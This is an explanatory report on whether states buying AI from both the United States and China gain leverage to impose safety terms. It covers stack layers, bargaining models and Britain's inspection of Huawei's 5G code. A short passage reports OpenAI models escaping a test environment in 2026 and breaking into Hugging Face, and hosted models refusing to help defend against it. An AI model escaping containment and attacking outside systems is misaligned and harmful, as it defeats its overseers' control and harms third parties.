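# Buying AI from both the United States and China: does it help a state impose safety requirements?

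## What does it mean to buy AI from both the United States and China?

Companies from the United States and China supply most of the technology that other countries need to run artificial intelligence, and many governments buy from both. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a deal with the American company Nvidia for advanced AI chips, and in September 2026 the Saudi start-up Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese model, as Chan and Tang reported in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026). Governments usually buy from both because American chips are better, Chinese models are cheaper, and they don't want to rely on one seller.

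Some governments also hope that a second seller will give them more say over what they buy. A health ministry might want a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or a cloud company to keep foreign agencies away from patient records. Getting such terms takes leverage, the ability to make another party accept a term it would otherwise refuse. A government's leverage depends heavily on which part of the technology it is buying, because some parts are far easier to replace than others, and a foreign government can switch some parts off.

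### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to run AI: chips, the data centres and networks around them, cloud services that rent out computing power, models, and the applications people use. People define the layers differently depending on their purpose. According to the law firm Steptoe, when the American government launched a programme in October 2025 to export a "full-stack" package, it included hardware, software such as models, data pipelines, and services such as cloud and networking. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts eight layers, starting with raw materials and energy, where China leads. It rates the United States and its partners as dominant in chips and cloud, and level with China in models.

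A buyer's position depends heavily on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. Users reach a hosted model through a service run by its developer or a cloud company. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run it without the developer. Lim and Wen observed in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (2026) that the leading American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open.

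| Layer | Main suppliers | How easily a buyer can replace it | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia; Huawei, mostly inside China | With great difficulty | The American government, for new chips. Installed chips keep running |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Slowly, because data and applications have to move | The provider, its home government, or the state where the data centre stands |
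| Hosted models | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Quickly, perhaps with some loss of quality | The developer or its home government, within hours |
| Open-weight models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu; Meta | Quickly | Nobody, for a downloaded copy. The developer can withhold later versions |

Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) estimates that Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of the computing capacity. Most developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free framework, and Nvidia's CUDA software makes those programs run fast on Nvidia's chips. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to rewrite code, give up ready-made libraries and accept uncertain performance. Economists call the money, time and performance lost in changing suppliers the switching cost. Huawei, which makes the Ascend AI chip, offers a plugin that lets ordinary PyTorch code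 run on its hardware. This removes part of the switching cost, but developers still report serious problems with Huawei's software.

Supply is probably the bigger obstacle to buying Chinese chips. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make the main component for between 1.2 million and a little over 6 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, and a shortage of advanced memory may keep the number of finished chips lower. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei has tried to place small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but those efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash. The American government holds that the chips contain American technology and violate its export controls. Washington can therefore obstruct both options, by refusing an export licence (the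 government permission needed to ship a controlled item) for Nvidia's chips and by threatening a country that takes Huawei's.

With cloud services, both the location and the operator of a data centre matter, because a state can claim legal authority over data centres on its territory and over its own companies wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48% of them by investment value. About 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, so the paper estimates the potential reach of American law at 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76% of the total. This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing power, and it may be too high because public data on Chinese projects is thin. A legal claim also falls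 short of control if the company resists or the host state objects. Still, both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so either government can demand data from a data centre in another country if one of its companies runs it.

Hosted models are the easiest layer to lose overnight. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Eighteen days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 was back. Customers could switch to other models in the meantime. Many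 companies already run several models side by side, as Goujon and colleagues point out, and changing a model is much easier than changing hardware. A Chinese substitute may be weaker, however, because Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023.

No government can revoke an open-weight model that a buyer has already downloaded. But later models may be harder to get, because some Chinese developers now require commercial users above a certain revenue to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing may become less keen on open releases as models become more capable. The buyer also needs chips to run the model, and outside China those are usually American.

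### Mixing within a layer and mixing across layers

Hedging means keeping working relations with rival suppliers or powers to avoid depending on any one of them. "Everyone is hedging," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang. In the summer of 2026, Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica, the American-led group on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China initiated.

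Buying AI from both the United States and China can mean two different things. A state can mix within a layer by keeping two suppliers for the same job, such as Nvidia and Huawei for chips or Amazon and Alibaba for cloud services. It can also mix across layers by using American suppliers for some jobs and Chinese suppliers for others, as Saudi Arabia does when it buys Nvidia chips and a Saudi company builds on a Chinese model. If a supplier refuses a contract term, only a supplier of the same product can replace it. A government that runs Alibaba's Qwen model on Nvidia chips can drop Qwen next month if it objects to something about the model, but it can't pressure Nvidia by threatening to switch to Qwen, because a model can't replace chips.

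One practice can lead to the other. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, designs its models to run on both Nvidia and Huawei processors, which makes it somewhat easier for a customer who starts with the model to adopt Huawei chips later. Goujon and colleagues expect Beijing to try to turn the appeal of Chinese models into reliance on Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centres. According to the Atlantic Council, the order is reversed in much of Africa, where Chinese network equipment and cheap handsets came first and Chinese AI services build on them.

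Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists possible sources of leverage other than a second supplier: critical minerals or cheap energy, a market too large for sellers to ignore, and valuable local data. Kazakhstan has the minerals and cheap electricity. The same work warns that a state may be able to use such an advantage only once, because suppliers then diversify away from it.

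### How many countries buy from both

China has provided official grants or loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary. This count, reported by Chan and Tang, is the most widely circulated. Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana, Bangladesh, Senegal, Cameroon and Kenya are among the largest recipients. An earlier count by Bouey, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)*, found 155 projects worth $4.5 billion in 65 countries between 2000 and 2017.

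"Enable" has a broad meaning in these numbers. AidData attributes the early growth to infrastructure such as data centres and fibre-optic cables, and most of the earlier period came before anyone was selling large language models. In the 77 countries, Chinese public money helped pay for digital infrastructure or AI applications. Some of them may have bought no Chinese chips or models, and the count excludes rich countries.

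Data on computing shows much less overlap. Researchers at the University of Oxford examined nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe and found 132 clusters of data centres equipped for AI in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The Decoder reported that American companies ran 87 of them, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. The United States has 26 of the clusters and China has 22, so at least 61 of the American-run clusters and at least 17 of the Chinese-run ones are abroad. South Africa was the only African country with any.

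Richardson and colleagues measured the overlap between American and Chinese operators in each country, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American firms were the only operators in 26 countries and Chinese firms in eight, mostly in Africa and South Asia. Both were present in five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. American firms held the larger share in all of these except Namibia, where the split was even. More than half of the projects had no identifiable operator, so the true number of countries with both could well be higher. Every AI project for which the researchers had chip information used American-designed chips.

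Recent openings have slightly widened the overlap. According to ITWeb, Huawei opened a cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres) in Egypt in 2024, a year after Alibaba opened regions in South Africa and Mozambique. But Goujon and colleagues describe Chinese providers as almost completely sidelined in the global market for AI cloud services.

Mixing across layers is far more common. Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE have made about half of all sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 countries since 2018, so many states already run American cloud services over partly Chinese networks. In 2025, models developed in China made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and American models made up 31%. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO, while *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists open or announced Amazon,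 Google and Microsoft cloud regions there. Takahiro Tsuchiya of Kyoto University of Foreign Studies told Chan and Tang that even Japan, a close American ally, will not rule out cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

### What a government might demand

A security requirement protects a system from intrusion, spying, theft, sabotage or diversion, which means passing controlled chips or computing power to a prohibited user. One example would be a rule to remove Chinese-made network equipment from sensitive government systems. Another would require data-centre companies to verify their customers' identities, so that a banned firm cannot rent controlled chips remotely.

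A safety requirement limits harm done by the AI system itself. Before a developer sells a model, a government might require outside experts to check whether it can find and exploit software flaws. It might also require developers to report serious incidents promptly. Goujon and colleagues describe an incident that would surely qualify, in which models belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, escaped a closed test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face.

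That break-in also showed how the two aims can conflict. Hugging Face first asked commercial hosted models for help against the attack, but they refused because of their safety guardrails. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines and contained the breach.

Either kind of requirement is of little use without assurance, the evidence that lets a buyer check that the supplier has met it. An inspector can find out in an afternoon who owns a server hall, but establishing how a model behaves under attack takes much longer. Anthropic says that the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch. None found a universal method, but the American government still suspended the model over what Anthropic understood to be a narrow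 one.

### How a state can impose its terms

Laws apply to every supplier in the market, including those the government never buys from. A familiar example is the requirement that companies process residents' data inside the country, an idea that *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) traces to a 2010 Chinese government white paper. Licensing applies to individual projects, so a state that grants permits for buildings, power or networks can attach conditions or refuse them. Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks in 12% of the projects they studied, and political or regulatory trouble in the host country was among the most frequent causes. States can therefore obstruct projects, although in the Netherlands the trouble came from environmental rules and had nothing to do with AI.

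A procurement contract binds only the supplier that signs it, but it can set detailed requirements. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* describes governments that now demand full control of operations and governance from American cloud providers, and in some cases majority local ownership. The providers have responded with "sovereign" versions of their products. A Stanford study, summarised by CIO Dive, found that these versions meet some of the demand for control but deepen customers' reliance on the same companies.

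Under certification, an assessor checks a product against a published standard, and the state can then limit sensitive work to products that pass. The European Union's draft scheme for cloud security also included rules that favoured European providers. The CSIS report, which The Republic of Agora (2025) republished, argues that such rules give visibility and political control but don't make the cloud technically safer. It cites a European estimate of annual losses between €29 billion and €610 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. Its point about technical security is stronger, but the June shutdown of Fable 5 shows that a foreign government can order even a secure service to shut down.

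Finally, a state can test products itself, as the British institute did with Fable 5. Testing requires scarce expertise and, for a hosted model, the developer's cooperation.

### Requirements that come from the supplier's government

Buyers can use all of these routes to make demands of suppliers, but a supplier's government can also impose demands on the buyer. The United States has made some bilateral trade deals, including one with Malaysia in October 2025, conditional on a commitment to align with American export controls. Goujon and colleagues read that commitment as implicitly covering Huawei's chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged Washington to help American firms sell AI infrastructure in countries such as Brazil, India and Kenya in return for alignment on export controls, security standards for data centres, and the removal of Chinese network hardware from sensitive systems.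 Carnegie's proposed conditions all concern security, not what a model might do.

Beijing's public message is softer and stresses openness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Chan and Tang that the messages differ because China still has to court third countries, whereas the United States already has a network of allies.

A government can also act on a supplier in its own country in ways that affect foreign buyers. Washington issued the Fable 5 order to Anthropic. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that, at around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. No foreign customer was a party to the order or the request.

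## When does a second supplier strengthen a buyer's demands?

Scholars studied dependence between buying and selling countries long before AI, and most began with the seller's power over the buyer. Their work suggests that a second supplier does more to protect a state from its suppliers' governments than to win it better terms from the suppliers.

### Dependence, exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that a state gains influence over a trading partner when it can cut off trade that the partner would struggle to replace. A small country that trades mostly with one large neighbour would lose a great deal if that trade stopped, while the neighbour may barely notice. The small country can protect itself by trading with more countries. Hirschman later found this account incomplete, observing in *Beyond asymmetry* that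 a dominant country usually gives the relationship less attention than the dependent one does, so the dependent country may work harder to escape than the dominant one works to keep its influence.

Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) reports that the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu recently tested the original idea. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest. Their finding covers trade as a whole, and AI chips are an exception because Nvidia dominates that market.

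The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that a state at the hub of a network others can't avoid can use its position to make them comply or punish them for refusing. They call this "weaponized interdependence". GeopolX's *Weaponized Interdependence* treats finance as the best-developed case. Most international trade settles in dollars through banks that American authorities regulate, so Washington can shut a country out of much of the world's financial system.

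*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) presents a formal model in which a dominant country, or hegemon, threatens to withhold an input unless foreign firms or governments do what it asks. The target can comply and keep the input (its inside option) or refuse and do without it (its outside option). The hegemon's power is the difference between what these two options are worth to the target, because the target will accept losses up to that amount to keep access.

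A hegemon's power over another state rises steeply as its share of an input that state buys approaches 100%. Clayton and colleagues call the difference between controlling 95% and 85% enormous, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized economy something to fall back on. They estimate that Russia, by reducing its reliance on Western finance after 2014, had roughly halved the American-led coalition's financial power over it by 2021. So a state may get most of the protection it wants from a modest second source, without splitting its purchases evenly. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how easily one product can replace another. Buying 10% of its chips from Huawei would protect a state only if its programs ran on them.

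All of this concerns refusing demands. Getting a supplier to accept one takes more, and another of Hirschman's books, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), helps explain why. A dissatisfied customer can leave (exit) or complain and press for change (voice). The possibility of exit usually makes voice more effective. But customers who can leave easily may not bother to complain, and if every seller has the same fault, unhappy customers just move from one to another. A health ministry that wants incident reports won't get them by switching from an American developer to a Chinese one that doesn't provide them either.

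### A worked example

The mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining lets us put numbers on this. It applies when two parties can both gain from a deal. In the simplest version, each gets what it would have had if the talks failed, which may be nothing, plus half of the extra gain from the deal.

In an invented example, a ministry wants to buy an AI package from supplier A. The package is worth 100 to the ministry, the list price is 70, and supplying it costs A 40, so each side gains 30 at the list price. The ministry then asks for a safety requirement, such as independent testing before each new version, which is worth 15 to the ministry and costs A 10. The ministry's alternative is to buy from supplier B, where its gain would be the value of B's package minus B's price and the cost of switching.

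Suppose the price is fixed at 70, and the ministry threatens to buy from B unless A agrees to the testing. A should believe the threat only if buying from B is worth more than 30 to the ministry, which is what the ministry gets from A without testing. If buying from B is worth 35, A agrees, because testing cuts its profit from 30 to 20, while losing the sale cuts it to zero. A would even accept a requirement that cost it 29. But if buying from B is worth more than 45, the ministry does better with B even if A agrees to the testing, so it leaves anyway. The second supplier therefore helps the ministry get testing from A only when buying from B is worth between 30 and 45.

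If the price is negotiable, the ministry and A can both be better off with the requirement, so they include it and bargain over the price. With the requirement, the package is worth 115 to the ministry and costs A 50, a joint gain of 65, compared with 60 without it. A ministry with no alternative gets half of the 65, so it nets 32.5 and pays 82.5. A ministry with an alternative worth 20 nets that amount plus half of the remaining 45, or 42.5, and pays 72.5. The ministry gets the testing in both cases, and the better alternative only lowers the price.

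Agreeing to a requirement can cost a supplier much more than the work of meeting it. If A agrees to testing for one ministry, fifty others may ask for the same. Suppose this precedent raises A's cost of complying to 40. The joint gain with the requirement is now 115 − 80 = 35, compared with 60 without it. A would want at least 40 for agreeing, and the ministry would pay at most 15, so they drop the requirement whatever B offers.

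| A's cost of complying | Ministry's alternative | Requirement in the contract? | Price | Ministry's net gain | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Yes | 82.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 20 | Yes | 72.5 | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| 40 | 0 | No | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 20 | No | 60 | 40 | 20 |

When the price is negotiable, a second supplier gives a buyer leverage over the price but not over the terms, because the parties include a term if the buyer values it at more than it costs the seller. The ministry pays for the requirement through a higher price. With no alternative supplier, it would pay 70 without the requirement and 12.5 more with it, for something worth 15 to the ministry. A second supplier gives leverage over terms mainly when the price is fixed, as it probably is for a small state that rents cloud computing or a hosted model at the published rate. Cheaper AI can still help safety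 indirectly, because the ministry could spend the 10 it saves on its own testing.

This result doesn't depend on the even split. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon makes the offer that is best for itself, which leaves the other side with exactly its outside option. The ministry would then net 0 without the alternative and 20 with it, and the requirement would still be in the contract. If anything, the simple Nash split overstates the alternative's effect. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that when a party must walk out for good to take an alternative, the alternative affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Here the alternative is worth 20 and the ministry would get 32.5 by staying, so on their account the alternative wouldn't even lower the price.

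The example counts only the requirement's value to the ministry, 15, but some safety requirements mostly protect people elsewhere. A ministry might value a test for dangerous biological knowledge at 5, too little to cover A's cost of 10, even if the world as a whole would gain far more. Joint purchasing is one possible remedy, since three ministries that each value a requirement at 15 could together cover a one-off cost of 40.

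### What the buyer needs

A second supplier strengthens a buyer's demands only if it sells a usable substitute for the same layer. How good the substitute has to be depends on the job. A Chinese model that trails the best American one by several months might be good enough for summarising court records but not for defending a power grid against hackers.

Switching costs reduce the value of the alternative. If B's package would leave the ministry with 35 and switching costs 15, the alternative is worth 20, and at a fixed price the threat to leave is not credible. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) predicts that these costs will rise as foreign platforms spread from offices into factories and infrastructure, because data will accumulate in proprietary systems, workers will learn platform-specific skills, and governments will be reluctant to disrupt services people depend on. A government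 therefore has the most leverage before it signs the first contract, and it may be wise to use some of it to secure a right to move its data and programs later.

A also has to need the sale. Suppose another customer will buy the same chips at 70. Losing the ministry then costs A nothing, so at a fixed price A will refuse any requirement that costs it money. If the price can move, the parties still include the requirement, but the ministry's gain falls from 32.5 to 17.5. Most countries are small customers for AI hardware. According to Brookings, Noetra, a Japanese initiative with investment from 44 companies and organisations, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. Even this flagship project in one of the world's largest economies is less than half of one per cent of a year's shipments of Nvidia's previous generation of chips.

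A large import bill doesn't show that the seller needs the buyer. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), which models how countries would switch among suppliers of each input, finds that removing the trade imbalance between two countries from the data hardly changes the balance of power between them. But Stanford FSI sees a short and probably shrinking period in which American leadership can shape how AI spreads. Washington may therefore want a deal more than Nvidia does, and might accept demands that a company with a full order book would refuse.

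The requirement creates a joint gain of only 5 (15 minus 10), so if checking A's compliance costs more than 5, the two sides are better off without the requirement. If nobody can check, A can promise to comply, collect the higher price and skip the work. A ministry that expects this won't pay for the promise.

Finally, the supplier's government must not have a veto, or must be unwilling to use it. The Fable 5 order overrode whatever customers had agreed with Anthropic. Paying more doesn't solve this, because the money goes to the supplier and the objection comes from its government. When governments bargain, political pressure matters. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models coercive trade bargaining. In the model, the outcome depends on the political pressure that shortages create on one side and lost export markets create on the other. So American firms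 that would lose sales may be a buyer's best allies in Washington. A veto is also less likely when the supplier's government wants the same thing as the buyer, as the American government does when a buyer asks for stronger protection against chip diversion.

Few purchases meet all of these conditions. Chip buyers lack an adequate substitute, their suppliers don't need the sale enough, and the purchase is subject to the veto. Hosted models have good substitutes and low switching costs, but they are also subject to the veto. A downloaded open-weight model is not, but a ministry that takes a free model often has no contract to negotiate and no payment to withhold.

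### How a second supplier can weaken the buyer's demands

Sellers and their governments also set conditions for buyers, such as identity checks on anyone who rents controlled chips, or limits on what a model may help with. A second supplier helps the buyer escape these terms too. Suppose A's package comes with a security condition that lowers the ministry's gain at the fixed price from 30 to 20. An alternative worth 25 is too weak to win the ministry any new term, but it makes a threat to leave over the security condition credible, so on this reasoning a buyer can remove a safeguard more easily than it can obtain one.

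AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes a possible future in which the United States restricts access to its best models and China, unable to close the gap, competes by offering much lower prices and "better conditions". Hugging Face had a good reason to switch to a Chinese model when guardrails hindered its work during the 2026 break-in, but a police force that wants to track journalists could also switch to get around guardrails.

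Splitting an order can also eliminate a requirement that a single order would have supported. A developer tests a model once, however many copies it sells, so testing still costs A 10 if the ministry buys half of its AI from A and half from B. But the testing now covers only half of the ministry's systems and is worth 7.5 rather than 15, so the parties leave it out. To cover everything, the ministry would need both suppliers to test, at a cost of 20 for a benefit of 15. It could instead buy everything from A and threaten to switch to B, but the threat weakens if nobody at the ministry knows how to run B's systems. Giving B a small share is a reasonable compromise. If B gets 10% of the purchases, testing A's 90% is worth 13.5, still more than the 10 it costs, and the ministry keeps some staff who know B's systems.

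Penalties for dealing with the other side can also weaken a buyer's position. At the fixed price, a penalty of 10 for buying from B would cut the value of that alternative from 35 to 25, and the threat to leave would no longer be credible. A penalty for merely keeping B available would do more harm, since the ministry would incur it even while buying from A. Clayton and colleagues explain that a hegemon might make this sort of demand because it gains power by worsening other countries' outside options, even when doing so destroys some of the value of trading. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed effort by middle powers to build shared AI capacity would provoke a reaction from Washington, which could include licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, pressure through security relationships, and tariffs on semiconductors. Demands for exclusivity, which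 American officials drafted in the summer of 2026, would go further.

### Hedging as insurance

Many governments that buy from both sides are hedging rather than trying to win contract terms. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist, defined hedging for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) as seeking insurance when the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. Hedgers actively stay neutral, diversify their partners, and quietly offset the risks of each relationship to keep a fallback position. The Korea Economic Institute's *Light or Heavy Hedging* (2020) adds that hedgers pursue opposing policies at the same time so that the effects cancel out and no power can accuse them of joining the other camp.

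Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* applies hedging to AI, recommending the use of capabilities from several countries as one of four ways for middle powers to gain control. This is sensible insurance against a shutdown, but it is hard to combine with a threat to leave. Such a threat works only if the supplier believes it, and a hedger takes care to show both sides that it won't leave either of them. A hedger can still threaten to place its next order elsewhere, but that is a smaller threat.

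Pressing for concessions may also make hedging more dangerous. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire* distinguishes hedging to limit risk from hedging to extract gains from the rivalry, and argues that the latter often raises the stakes and leaves a state more vulnerable. A state that asks two rival powers to outbid each other on safety terms aims to limit risk, but its method looks a lot like extracting gains.

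Korolev's *When Hedging Fails* argues that a smaller state's success at hedging depends on how uncertain the balance between the great powers is, what protection the state can call on, and how prudent its leaders are. Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed, while Malaysia, Vietnam and the Philippines have kept hedging, though with more difficulty. Hedging is easy while nobody knows which way the balance will shift and gets harder as the rivalry intensifies. The five cases are about territory and sovereignty, where mistakes do far more damage than in procurement, and Korolev presents them as an initial test of the theory. Still, they point to a problem for AI buyers. A state is most likely to need its second supplier during a crisis between Washington and Beijing, which is also when the penalties for having one are likely to be highest.

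### Do middle powers have bargaining room?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is optimistic that countries with some technical strength and ties to both powers can act as brokers between them. Tran argues that even full access to a model's parameters may not reveal why it produced a given answer, and that different methods of explaining a model can contradict each other. Companies and governments also have commercial and military reasons to keep their systems closed. Regulators therefore check the process around the model, through certification, audits and disclosure, instead of trying to understand the model itself. Medicines regulators similarly approved drugs based on trials and later monitoring, without a full account of how the drugs worked. Under this approach, authority shifts to whoever runs checks that others trust. The United States and China can't verify each other's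 AI, which Tran thinks lets trusted countries in between take on this role.

Tran's three cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix, its two big memory-chip makers, keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. Singapore issued a governance framework in 2019 that industry groups adopted as a template, and it hosts data centres for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. India used its 2023 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to steer discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

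These are real achievements, but Tran does not show a supplier changing a product because a buyer asked in any of these cases. South Korea won an exemption from US rules, but by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke it, so the US still held a veto. India influenced the wording of international statements. Singapore comes closest, because trusted certification would supply the assurance that a buyer needs. But certification puts pressure on suppliers only if those without it lose business. Medicines regulators could make drug companies run trials because they could keep a drug off the market.

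Opacity also weakens the buyer's position, because a ministry that can't see inside a model has trouble checking whether the developer has met its requirement. Tran calls the cases an initial exploration and doesn't claim that a central position in the network leads directly to leverage.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that middle powers can't do much to influence how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models, the most advanced ones, and that safety advocates should stop asking them to try. His main example is the European Union's AI Act. European officials have repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and Leicht expects developers to enlist the American administration against any provision they find too burdensome. He thinks such rules work best when officials negotiate them quietly, as with Europe's data protection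 law, and that AI is now too prominent for that. Washington now watches closely who regulates its technology companies, whereas Hirschman's dominant country had its attention elsewhere. Leicht also objects that a country pressing for safer frontier models uses scarce leverage on a benefit that mostly goes to the rest of the world, the same problem faced by the ministry that values a test at 5.

Leicht's case rests mostly on the veto, and the June 2026 shutdown supports that part of it. He concedes more about the developer's need for the sale than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that when a market is vital and a separate product is impractical, conditions for entering the market change how companies develop their models everywhere. This also makes the conditions expensive, because a developer that complies for one customer has to comply for all of them, which is how a cost of 10 becomes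 a cost of 40. His prediction that Europe would back down also remains unconfirmed. Brookings takes a more favourable view of the record, noting that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave, but it too thinks that regulation without a domestic technology industry only manages dependence and doesn't end it.

Leicht and Tran disagree partly because they have different requirements in mind. Leicht is writing about rules on development, such as what a company must test before it releases a frontier model anywhere. Tran's certificates and audits often concern how a system runs in one place. Terms about where a ministry's data is stored, or how soon the ministry is told about a fault, set a weaker precedent and give Washington less reason to object. Leicht's argument applies much less to such terms, and a middle power has a fair chance of getting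 them, at least if it pays for them.

Buying from both sides plays a small part in either account. In an earlier essay for AI Frontiers, Leicht allows that middle powers might balance between the United States and China if both treat AI mainly as something to sell, but he sees much less room for this if they lock down their best systems. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he grants that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says using it would be economically suicidal. South Korea has such a position, with more than 60% of the world's memory-chip output according to the projection Tran cites. It would hold this advantage even if it bought every chip and model from the United States.

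## Did buyers' demands make Huawei's 5G equipment more secure?

Huawei, the Chinese company behind the Ascend chips, is also the world's largest maker of telecom network equipment. From the mid-2000s many European operators bought that equipment, and their governments worried that Beijing could use it to spy on their networks or shut them down. Operators could also buy from two other large suppliers, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. Britain inspected Huawei's products more closely than any other country did and published the results every year, so its experience is the best-documented test of whether a buyer with other options can make a vendor improve. Huawei opened its code to British inspectors and repaired the flaws they reported. But by the end of 2020 the inspectors still hadn't seen a lasting improvement in how Huawei built its software, which was the change they wanted most.

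### The evaluation centre in Banbury

In 2005 BT, Britain's largest telecom company, chose Huawei as a supplier for a big network upgrade. In November 2010 the government and Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, agreed its budget and gave it source code, the readable instructions that programmers write. The staff searched the code for weaknesses and analysed equipment in the combinations that British operators had installed. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

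Britain therefore relied on inspectors who worked for the company they inspected. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this in 2013, and the next year the government set up an Oversight Board to check the centre's independence and competence. A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, had the final say over which products the centre examined, and the accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

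The arrangement seems to have worked well as a form of inspection. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), 39 staff produced 30 reports in 2020 despite the pandemic, and the auditors found only minor lapses. For example, Huawei delivered hardware late for six of nine requests, but this did not disrupt the centre's work.

### Limited assurance and a $2 billion pledge

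The HCSEC Oversight Board told the National Security Adviser in its *2016 Annual Report* that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks from Huawei's role in critical networks. The board could give only limited assurance of this in its *Annual Report 2018*.

One reason was that the inspectors couldn't confirm they were reading the right code. Equipment runs on binary code, which a program called a compiler produces from source code. If an inspector compiles the source code and the result differs from the software in the network, the inspector may have checked code that the network doesn't run. Engineers call a match "binary equivalence", and Huawei's build process was too disorderly to provide it. Another reason was that many of Huawei's circuit boards depended on an outside company's old operating system, which was due to lose mainstream support in 2020.

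The next year's findings were worse. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), Huawei's programmers widely ignored basic secure coding practices, misused functions meant to prevent memory errors, and suppressed warnings from tools that check code automatically. In one base-station product, the inspectors found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, so a flaw fixed in one copy could remain in dozens of others. The HCSEC Oversight Board saw no material progress since 2018 and again gave only limited assurance in its *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

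IT World Canada noted that the inspectors blamed bad engineering, not Chinese spies. In Huawei's (2019) reply to the board, Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, said the report had confirmed there were no backdoors, meaning hidden ways into the equipment. He overstated the finding, because inspectors who can't match the source code to the product can't rule out a backdoor in the product. Whether a flaw is deliberate also matters less than it seems to, since a hostile state can exploit a careless one just as easily.

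Huawei responded mainly with money, saying in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* that its directors had resolved in November 2018 to transform its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. It planned to spend this over five years, or about $400 million a year, which is less than 3% of the roughly $15 billion it spent on research and development in 2018. Skadden reported that the HCSEC Oversight Board found no credible plan behind the figure. In its *Annual Report 2020*, the board again gave only limited assurance and asked for sustained evidence of better engineering.

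### From a 35% cap to a ban

On 28 January 2020 the government announced how operators should treat high-risk suppliers. These are suppliers that a government judges untrustworthy because of who controls them, whatever the quality of their products. Operators had to keep them out of the network core, which routes traffic, and away from sensitive places such as nuclear sites and military bases. High-risk suppliers could provide up to 35% of the access network, which includes the masts and antennas that connect phones to the core. The government also required a special plan for each high-risk supplier, and Huawei's included continuing the evaluation centre's work.

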